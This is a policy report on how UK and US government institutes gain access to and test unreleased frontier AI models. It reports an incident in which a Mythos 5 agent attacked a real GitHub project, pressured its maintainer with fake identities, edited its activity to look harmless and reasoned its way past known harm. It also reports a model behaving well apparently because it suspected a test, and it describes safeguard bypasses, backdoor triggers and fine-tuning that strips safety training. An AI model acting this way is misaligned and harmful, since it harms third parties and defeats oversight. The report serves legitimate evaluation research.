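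AISI must still secure the machines it rents from Amazon. In the *Misconfigurations* study, AISI had AI models attack a test copy of its platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step attack that let it reach other users' work and data. The tokens for that attack cost less than £150. A basic commercial alarm system detected nothing, although a more advanced one flagged some of the activity. The copy contained no real data, but AISI says the findings applied equally to the live platform, and it has since fixed the faults.

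A leak from this platform could expose test questions, results and methods for defeating safeguards. Mistakes in AISI's own set-up look like a more immediate threat than spying by Amazon.

### When the supplier has a stake in the results

Amazon, whose computers AISI uses for its research, is also a large investor in Anthropic and develops its own AI models. Amazon could lose money if AISI found a serious danger in a Claude model.

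Changing suppliers would not easily remove the conflict, because the other two large American cloud companies have similar interests. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google develops the Gemini models. AISI also has research partnerships with both. It expanded its existing partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers testing for dangerous capabilities.

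The usual reply is that a cloud contract gives the supplier no control over AISI's findings. Amazon rents out computers but does not choose which models AISI tests or approve AISI's reports. It also has strong commercial reasons not to interfere. Governments and banks keep sensitive data on its servers, and many would leave if they learned that Amazon had read a customer's files to protect an investment.

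This reply is largely convincing about findings, but Amazon could still disrupt AISI's work by raising its prices, running short of chips or ending the service. AISI would then have to move to another supplier, which would take time because engineers would have to rewrite the part of the platform built with CDK, Amazon's tool for describing a cloud system in code. Inspect, the software AISI uses to run its evaluations, is open source and would be easier to move.

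The UK government announced that AWS would provide up to £5 million in cloud credits for the Alignment Project, an AISI-led fund for outside research on keeping AI systems under control. Amazon is free not to renew the donation, so AISI might hesitate to offend the company. But the credits support outside researchers, so losing them would not stop AISI's own evaluations.

AISI has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, a company in which Amazon invests. In October 2026 it released an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs rely on, during one of AISI's tests. This is some evidence that AISI does not treat Anthropic leniently for Amazon's sake, but it is limited because outsiders cannot see which findings AISI chose not to publish.

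The conflict with cloud suppliers seems real but manageable. AISI could spend some time and money to replace Amazon, whereas only Anthropic can supply an unreleased Claude model. Public supercomputers reduce the problem further. Nvidia also develops AI models, but once its chips are installed in Bristol, the university decides who uses them.

### The United States, the European Union and Australia

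CAISI has far less money for computing than AISI. If it spent its entire $10 million budget renting GPUs at $3 an hour, it would get about 3.3 million GPU-hours, or 7% of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year, and would have nothing left for staff. CAISI therefore cannot build a large cluster of its own and has to borrow or rent what it needs.

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, including classified systems for work on nuclear weapons. A classified system could in principle host the kind of secret test that Isambard-AI cannot. But CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, so it needs the Energy Department's agreement to use a laboratory's machine and has to compete with that department's own projects. To test a closed model on an isolated classified network, CAISI would also need the developer to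 install a copy there.

Testing bodies can also divide the work. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Each body can run an open-weight model on whatever machines it has and compare results with the other.

The EU AI Office buys some of its evaluation work from outside contractors, so it doesn't have to hire every specialist and build every test environment itself. But the contractors need computing power too. If they rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, they face the same conflict over suppliers as AISI, but it is harder for the public to see. The Commission would have to ask about suppliers in its contracts.

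Europe's public alternative is EuroHPC, a partnership through which the EU and participating countries share supercomputers. Britain is a member, and the UK government says this gives British researchers access to some of the world's largest machines. Like AIRR, EuroHPC mainly serves research and industry. The AI Office or its contractors could use it to study open-weight models, but they would still depend on developers for access to closed ones.

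A smaller institute can save on engineering by using another institute's work. In May 2026, for example, Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed to collaborate with AISI on evaluation methods and share research findings. It can also use AISI's free software and the accompanying collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI says other government institutions have already adopted its tools.

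A small institute may not need many chips. Renting enough to run a one-trillion-parameter model costs about $5,500 a week, so an institute could do this a few times a year, whenever an important open-weight model came out, without owning a supercomputer. Retraining such a model in full takes about fifteen times as many chips, and a partner with a share of a public machine would be most useful for that.

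## On what terms do developers let governments test unreleased models?

In Britain and the United States, developers voluntarily submit unreleased models for government testing. Developers and the two governments have announced a series of deals since 2023, but the published documents contain few terms.

### From Bletchley to the first joint tests

At an international AI safety summit hosted by the UK at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading AI companies and a group of governments agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement set no deadlines and was not legally binding.

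Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not let AISI test a model before release. Several countries were setting up their own institutes by then, so a company that gave one institute access could expect requests from the others.

That spring the American and British institutes signed a memorandum agreeing to work together on tests. The Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented it as following through on Bletchley. This cooperation let a developer satisfy both governments by handing over a model once. In June 2024 Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British institute before release, and the British institute shared its results with the American one.

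OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first formal American agreements in August 2024, giving the US institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published the Claude results on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI's full release.

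### The American agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the partners, but MeriTalk identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with those being the two companies that had signed in 2024.

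CAISI now has agreements with five developers. NIST did not say what changed for the first two, and its announcement includes no test windows, rate limits or publication rules for any of them.

NIST said that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they sometimes don't. It also said that staff from other parts of government may take part in evaluations, and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. A developer that gives CAISI access to a model may also be giving other agencies access.

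The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Testers could ask a model there about a real pathogen or military network, which AISI has agreed not to do on company servers. NIST did not explain the technical arrangements, but some developers already have experience with classified systems. OpenAI, for example, has a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems.

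NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations combines tests before release with assessments afterwards, so it is unclear how many involved unreleased models. Some did, because NIST says the total includes advanced models that were still not public in May.

NIST describes the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, which helps when a new kind of model needs a new kind of test. That flexibility also lets officials and companies change the terms without outsiders noticing, and the people who negotiated the agreements may not stay long. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI's director lost his job within days of being hired in April, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has been filling in since.

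### The British memoranda

The UK government has published memoranda of understanding with three developers. All three memoranda come from AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They deal largely with economic growth, public services and science, and little of the text covers testing.

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, signed in February 2025, the two sides agreed to continue their research with AISI into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would keep working with AISI to "research and evaluate" them. Neither text includes a promise to hand over a model before release.

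DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and is even vaguer. The two sides will work together to understand capabilities and risks, and this work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. The memorandum contains no promise of pre-release access either.

Both memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. But both state that they do not affect any binding agreements, which allows for separate contracts. Some probably exist, because a company would be unlikely to send an unreleased model to outsiders without a signed confidentiality agreement. If the government published those contracts, they would show more about AISI's access than the memoranda do.

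DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) came out in December. The agreement runs for 36 months, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025). A separate research memorandum between the company and AISI accompanied it. Google DeepMind (2025) says this second memorandum includes shared access to its "proprietary models, data and ideas", while AISI mentions joint publications and shared data and ideas, but not models.

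The difference may be an accident of drafting. In any case, access for research differs from access for a pre-release test, because a researcher studying how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning can use last year's model. AISI says the new research builds on its existing testing work with the company. Fortune (2025) reports that AISI tests models from Google DeepMind and other developers under voluntary agreements.

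The British public knows about AISI's tests of unreleased models mainly because AISI and the companies disclose them afterwards. It does not know what a company has to do under any of the agreements, or how much notice a company must give before it stops giving AISI access.

### The White House preview

In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) (Executive Order 14409) told several US departments to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework that gives the government another way to get early access to models. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access if it does, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

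The order defines a covered model by its hacking ability. Officials must develop a classified set of tests and decide what result makes a model covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not obviously qualify.

The framework itself appears to use a different description. Unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A month later, one of the sources who spoke to Axios summed up the definition as the government telling companies that the companies know when they are making a new frontier model.

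The White House has not released the framework, so most of what is public about it comes from such sources. Officials sent companies a draft, received their corrections, and presented the final version at a meeting in early August. Nobody could scan or photograph it there, so some participating companies are working from memory.

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks much of this secrecy is unnecessary. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she accepts that governments have good reason to review models with advanced hacking skills before release. But she points out that export rules for encryption long used published thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish a threshold of ability or computing power that triggers a review.

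The comparison is fair about companies' need for certainty, but a good threshold would be harder to write for AI. Unlike a key's length in bits, a model's score on a hacking test varies with test conditions such as the token budget. A published threshold would need to include those conditions, and some of them might be secret. A threshold based on training compute would be easier to publish, but compute is only loosely related to what a model can do.

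The framework leaves out open models and will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Yet a test before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer can withdraw or patch a closed model but can't take back published weights. Fortune (2026) reports that some smaller developers fear customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

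It is also unclear how this review fits with CAISI's. The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the main role to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, and requires them only to consult the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST. Axios' sources expected officials from across the administration, rather than one office, to review the models. So a developer might send the same model to CAISI under one agreement and to a different group of officials under the framework.

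### How voluntary is the preview?

The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence, but events over the following weeks made some observers doubt that companies could refuse in practice.

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. By De Mooy's count, Anthropic's most advanced models were unavailable for nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

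The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, and part of its case rests on the assumption that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Altman's own account is better evidence, since it shows the company giving up a launch plan because officials asked it to.

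But that request was about who could use GPT-5.6 after launch. The think tank gives no example of the government punishing a company for refusing to let officials test a model. A developer might reasonably fear being punished for refusing, and that fear could make the American preview much like an obligation. Both governments describe their access as voluntary, but AISI has no such leverage over American companies.

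### Which model and which version?

A testing body can ask for a model, but it may not know which unreleased models exist. NIST and DSIT have published no list of models that a developer must offer. The 2024 American agreements referred to "major" new models, which leaves a company to decide whether an update counts as major. The framework also appears to rely on companies, since a developer has to come forward with a model before the NSA can determine whether it is covered.

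The developer also chooses which version to submit. At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Developers go on training a model until shortly before launch, so a test of an earlier version may miss a skill that the final version has, or find a fault that the developer later removes.

Testing a nearly finished model also has a drawback. If testers find a serious problem in the last week before release, the company has to choose between a rushed repair and an expensive delay. Giving testers an early version and then the final one would largely solve this, though it would require more work from both sides. The public documents do not show whether any developer has promised to do that.

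Testers also cannot count on keeping access to an unreleased version. AISI had to finish part of its sabotage study without the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5.

### When does testing start, and how long does it last?

Few figures for test windows are public, and they do not all measure the same thing. To compare them, the table shows how many median-length runs (42.6 hours each) a single GPT-6 Astra agent could finish, one after another, on AISI's Zero Energy network.

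| Window | Length | What ends it | Zero Energy runs by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of the US order, May 2026 | at least 90 days | public release | 50 or more |
| Final US order, June 2026 | up to 30 days | release to trusted partners | 16 at most |
| AISI's Zero Energy tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 4 days at most | not public | 2 at most |

Axios reported the draft's minimum of 90 days. Within two weeks, that had become a maximum of 30, so a developer that gave the government a model for a single day would still comply with the final order.

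The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. News reports often describe them as a period before public release, which can come later. GPT-5.6 went to its first partners on 26 June, and the news that OpenAI could launch it broadly came 12 days later, on 8 July. If the government received a model a full 30 days before the partners, and the same gap followed, it would have the model for 42 days before the public did. Officials could use the extra 12 days to finish a test, but the partners would already have the model.

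Thirty days would be enough for AISI's light and standard rounds of testing but tight for the deepest one, particularly if it requires a trial with human participants.

AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra are the best-documented short test, but they cover only the Zero Energy runs. AISI may have had the model for longer and spent the rest of the time on other work. It has not published when OpenAI provided the model. The institutes also did not make clear how long they spent on each part of the 2024 joint tests when they published their findings.

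Some testers outside government also get little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, while a tester of the older GPT-4 recalled having six months.

Sometimes testers get no access before release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without the usual safety documentation. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise that developers had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about their safety testing and any part governments played in it. Google replied that it had honoured its commitments and that AISI had tested the model, but it told TIME that AISI had received the model only after the March release.

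Google had labelled the March version experimental and did not declare the model ready for general use until June. If June counts as the release, AISI may have tested the model before it. But the public could already use the March version, so the label would have made little difference to someone trying to misuse it. What a promise of access "before release" guarantees depends on how release is defined, and the developer usually defines it.

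### Rate limits and safeguards

Developers and testing bodies have published almost nothing about rate limits. Neither NIST's announcement nor the British memoranda mention them.

AISI's results give a rough lower bound on the token limit in one case. AISI fit twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs into four days, so it must have run at least two agents at once for some of that time. OpenAI must therefore have allowed at least about 158,000 tokens a minute, assuming the model's median pace. The true limit could have been many times higher, and if it wasn't, AISI would have had trouble running its other cyber tests in the same week.

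More is known about whether developers turn off safeguards for testers. NIST says CAISI "frequently" gets models with safeguards reduced or removed, and AISI has said that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off when it tested both Astra models on Zero Energy. Testers cannot switch off a filter that runs on the developer's servers, so the developer has to do it for them or give them a special account. The documents do not show which developers refuse such requests, or for which subjects. A company might remove its cyber filters but keep those for biology, and testers cannot plan for that if they learn only on the first day which safeguards are still on.

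The White House framework also places restrictions on the government. Axios' sources described high-security environments for the models and detailed logs of who uses them. The order also makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. These measures protect the developer from theft and leaks. Depending on who keeps the logs, they could also reveal to the developer what the testers were trying, which AISI's founders bargained to avoid in 2023.

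### What may the public learn?

A testing body that depends on a developer's goodwill is unlikely to publish something the developer has asked it to keep secret. Neither government has released the clauses on publication, so it is unknown how far developers can insist on secrecy.

The American order makes nondisclosure one of the conditions of government access. It provides for officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention the public. Under the framework, neither the government nor a company has to publish results or even say whether a model was reviewed, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies may disclose their own participation, as Altman did when he said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. They have an obvious reason to mention a review that went well, but none to reveal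 that they skipped one.

Developers are responsible for only some of this silence. CAISI published assessments until the administration stopped it in June 2026, and Congress began asking for an explanation in August. By then, OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

AISI publishes more, but British ministers have declined to tell Parliament which models it has or may get access to, citing commercial confidentiality and security.

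The commercial reason for secrecy is strong for an unreleased model. Confirming that AISI had a model called, say, Gemini 5 would reveal to Google's rivals that a launch was near. The security reason also has some force, because attackers could use a list of the models AISI had tested to work out which ones were untested. Both reasons become weaker once a model is on sale, and companies themselves often announce that AISI has tested their products.

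Because of this refusal, MPs would have no way to tell if a developer stopped supplying models, since ministers could give the same answer as before. The government could reduce this problem without naming anything by publishing how many unreleased models AISI tested each year, how many companies supplied them, and the shortest and longest test windows. NIST's count of 40 evaluations shows that a government can publish such a figure without upsetting the companies, although a useful figure would separate tests done before release from those done after.

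It is also unclear how far a deal with one government limits a developer's dealings with another. In August, Axios' sources could not say whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners under the White House framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other countries. AISI had lost part of its access by then.

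## What does deeper access reveal, and why do developers limit it?

Outside testers who get an unreleased model usually get only black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that such access cannot support a rigorous audit, however skilled the testers are. Developers reply that deeper access puts their most valuable secrets at risk and could let dangerous versions of their models escape. AISI's work in 2025 and 2026 has produced evidence for each side.

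### Why a clean result proves little

Finding nothing in a black-box test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the testers make assumptions about how it works.

Suppose testers send 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from the kind that customers will send, and see no failures. They can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of clean tests. That still allows about a thousand failures in a million conversations. Attackers also search for the rare input that works and then reuse it, rather than choosing prompts at random.

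Sampling is almost useless against some faults. Someone who tampers with a model's training can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. If the phrase is four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10 million billion possibilities. Trying them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years.

Casper and colleagues also object that testers write prompts based on what they expect to go wrong, so their blind spots carry over into the results. They add that black-box access prevents testers from examining the parts of a system separately. If a request for help with a toxin fails, testers may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. The difference would matter if someone stole the weights, because the thief would get the trained refusals but not the filter.

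The paper has co-authors from Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and would benefit from better access. But the paper also acknowledges evidence against its case. Prompts written by people remain among the most effective attacks on language models. Testers can also calculate an attack on an open-weight model and try it on a closed one, which is how researchers found several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

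Black-box access can also be enough to prove that a model is dangerous. AISI didn't need to see inside the Astra models to show that they could solve Zero Energy, although it needed OpenAI to turn off their safeguards. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest when a testing body wants to tell ministers that a model *can't* do something.

### What internals and background information add

Prompts that testers calculate from a model's gradients often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. Testers can also alter the model's activations directly. If the model still refuses when they push its internal state towards compliance, it will probably resist ordinary prompts too, though the evidence for this comes mainly from image models.

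Activations can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by matching its answers to their politics. A black-box tester can only compare answers for signs of flattery, while a white-box tester can train a simple program to guess from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program can't tell, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. If it can, the model has the information but may not be using it.

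These methods are still immature. A simple program might miss information that a model stores in a complicated form, and researchers don't yet know how to analyze the largest models thoroughly. White-box access lets testers look for stronger evidence but doesn't guarantee they'll find it.

Grey-box access, though limited, can save testers a lot of sampling. If a model starts to comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. If they can read the probability of each possible first word, they may spot the risk in a single query.

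Background information helps testers decide where to look. If they know what the developer has already tested, they can spend a short test window on what it hasn't. They also save time if the developer shares its training code, because finding good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how little information testers sometimes get. For example, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. The statement was of some use, but METR could not use it to check the quality of OpenAI's tests. For that, testers need the full internal reports and transcripts.

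### Fine-tuning and the upper limit of ability

Safety training often hides a dangerous ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples.

To measure a hidden ability, testers record the model's score on a set of questions. They then train it on different questions with good answers and run the original test again. If the score jumps after only a few examples, the model probably had most of the knowledge already, because a few examples can't teach it much. Training removes refusals and helps a model that had the knowledge but misunderstood the task. Training should also make it harder for a model to underperform on purpose.

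Charnock and colleagues therefore say that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on a model's abilities. This bound is still an estimate, since someone with better data or more skill might get better results from the same model. Fine-tuning can also lead testers to overestimate the original model's abilities, because a large enough set of training examples teaches it things it did not know. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, which an attacker could train in the same way. For a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune, the result may exaggerate the danger unless someone steals the weights.

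In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford fine-tuned a closed model through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They got the model to answer harmful multiple-choice questions even though each training example looked harmless on its own.

But a public fine-tuning service covers only models already on sale, and the company can screen the training data. To test an unreleased model properly, a state testing body needs what Charnock and colleagues call "unfiltered" fine-tuning, which lets it train on any data it likes. AISI was asking for fine-tuning access in 2024, but it is unclear whether a developer has ever allowed it for an unreleased model. CAISI often gets models with reduced safeguards, but a developer can supply those without letting CAISI train anything.

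### Matching access to risk

Not every model needs the deepest tests. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning on the tester's own data | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
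| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels were designed partly to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for but does not define. The code does give a figure for time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

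The scheme is circular because a developer has to know how capable a model is before choosing the level of access, but a shallow test may miss the ability that would justify a deeper one. Testers could avoid this by starting with the developer's internal results, or by asking for AL3 whenever a model used far more computing power in training than its predecessor.

The labels could also cause confusion. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but sorts some kinds of access differently. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Charnock and colleagues count access to this raw reasoning as black-box (AL1), while Hurel and colleagues put it in AL2. A testing body that accepted "AL1 access" might therefore find that it could not read the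 model's reasoning. It would be safer to list each kind of access separately.

### The safeguard tests of 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how AISI and CAISI had tested their safeguards with much more than ordinary access.

OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological content, and unreleased prototypes of its protections against biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI turned off individual safeguards on request, so that testers could attack the remaining ones separately.

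Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, AISI found several ways around the model's trained refusals, according to the system card, the safety report published with the model. In most cases OpenAI's monitor still flagged the harmful answer. One method got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still fixing the problem when it published the card. OpenAI said an ordinary user who tried to develop this method would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

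CAISI's main finding was two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. Early access had helped CAISI understand how the system worked, and it found the flaws after the product's release. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Anthropic let the two institutes test its models in several configurations, from no protection to the full set of filters, and showed them the score the filters gave each message. The institutes found a general way to disguise harmful conversations, which led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguard system instead of just blocking that method.

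It is hard to say how much the extra access contributed to these results, because nobody gave a second team the same task with only black-box access. The companies, which are the main source for the results, said that it helped. Real attackers have months or years to look for flaws, while AISI has a short test window, and inside information partly makes up for that. A flaw found with inside information may therefore be one that attackers could eventually find without it, though a critic could object that they never would.

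### The Mythos 5 investigation

The most detailed example of what extra access can reveal began with a security failure at AISI. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It had given the models internet access and had the developers' cyber filters turned off to see the most the models could do.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team found that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

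AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, the Mythos 5 agent created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintains the project into approving its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

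AISI accepted part of the blame because a mistake in the instructions for some runs gave the agent the false impression that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

At that point, AISI could not tell how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent's reasoning included "GitHub is genuinely real", but that it apparently still concluded the developers were part of the exercise.

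AISI investigated this question in a follow-up study published on 23 October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Agents write summaries when the record of their work grows too long. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

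After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would be both. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested for good behaviour. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often.

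AISI had the full, unsummarised reasoning of every model it studied, but only some of its findings depended on it. Testers could measure attack rates and collect answers to direct questions from outputs alone, though they still needed access to Mythos 5 with its cyber filters off. A black-box tester with that access could therefore have found the gap between what the model said and what it did.

The raw reasoning showed that models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Without it, AISI could not have distinguished models that ignored the danger from those that considered it and explained it away before attacking. The reasoning also led the researchers to suspect that Opus 5.5 was behaving well because it thought it was being tested.

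When AISI asked models whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 was the one that most often gave clearly invalid reasons for answering "no". For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. AISI used the model's answers to measure how common these errors were, then found a similar pattern in a preliminary look at its reasoning. Every clearly invalid argument favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue, which was that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning".

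AISI acknowledged that even the raw reasoning was not enough to identify why the model behaved this way, according to The Indian Express. A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's safety training worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but say that testing this would require detailed information about the training. Anthropic has that information, which is the kind that Casper and colleagues want auditors to have.

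*AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first response, in August, stressed the unusual set-up, describing the conditions as "deliberately permissive". The company also said it had found no evidence that the model had escaped its secure environment. AISI agreed on both points.

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day as AISI's follow-up. When it restarted the task from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. These figures make Mythos 5 look more exceptional than AISI's do, but the two studies used different set-ups, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

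Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the failures were worth studying because they pointed to wider problems with the model's conduct. AISI is less confident about monitoring in general. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic itself said one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Anthropic had already found "biased reasoning" in a September review of its own incidents. AISI may be right about that monitor even if another Anthropic system would have caught the GitHub attack.

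### Why developers hold back

Developers mainly fear that someone will steal a model's weights. A thief could run the model without having paid to develop it, and could fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues note that after Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

Developers can also lose secrets without handing over the weights. Researchers have worked out details of a model's design from the word probabilities it returned, and a competitor can train an imitation on many of a model's answers. Charnock and colleagues add that testers who work with several companies could accidentally carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

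Helpful-only models pose a different risk, because a criminal who stole a tester's password could use one immediately. Testers need these models to do their job, so a developer can't remove the risk just by withholding the weights.

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals, including through fine-tuning, as the riskiest kind of access, because an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. This rating seems too high for fine-tuning in a government test, because testers can work on a separate copy that never reaches customers, and the developer can delete it afterwards. The remaining danger is that someone uses or leaks the altered copy before it is deleted.

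Google supported the RUSI project, which may therefore reflect developers' concerns more than testers'. The project also covers only private companies and independent researchers as testers, so Hurel and colleagues do not consider whether a government's own vetting and secure buildings would reduce the risk.

AISI's July incident strengthens the developers' case for limiting testers' access. AISI gave a powerful model, with its filters off, open access to the internet and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.

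However, keeping the weights from AISI did nothing to prevent the incident. AISI had allowed the agents onto the internet, so they did not break out of its test environment. Tighter network controls would have helped much more than shallower access. Keeping tests inside the company would not solve the problem either, since OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported incidents in their own cyber evaluations. AISI is now adding live monitoring and no longer grants internet access by default.

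Developers have practical and commercial reasons for limiting access too. Supporting outside testers takes staff time, and a serious finding can delay a launch. Casper and colleagues note that in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

### Safer ways to open a model

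One solution is for testers to work at the developer's offices, on machines the developer controls. They can then examine the weights, activations and gradients without taking anything off site. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors.

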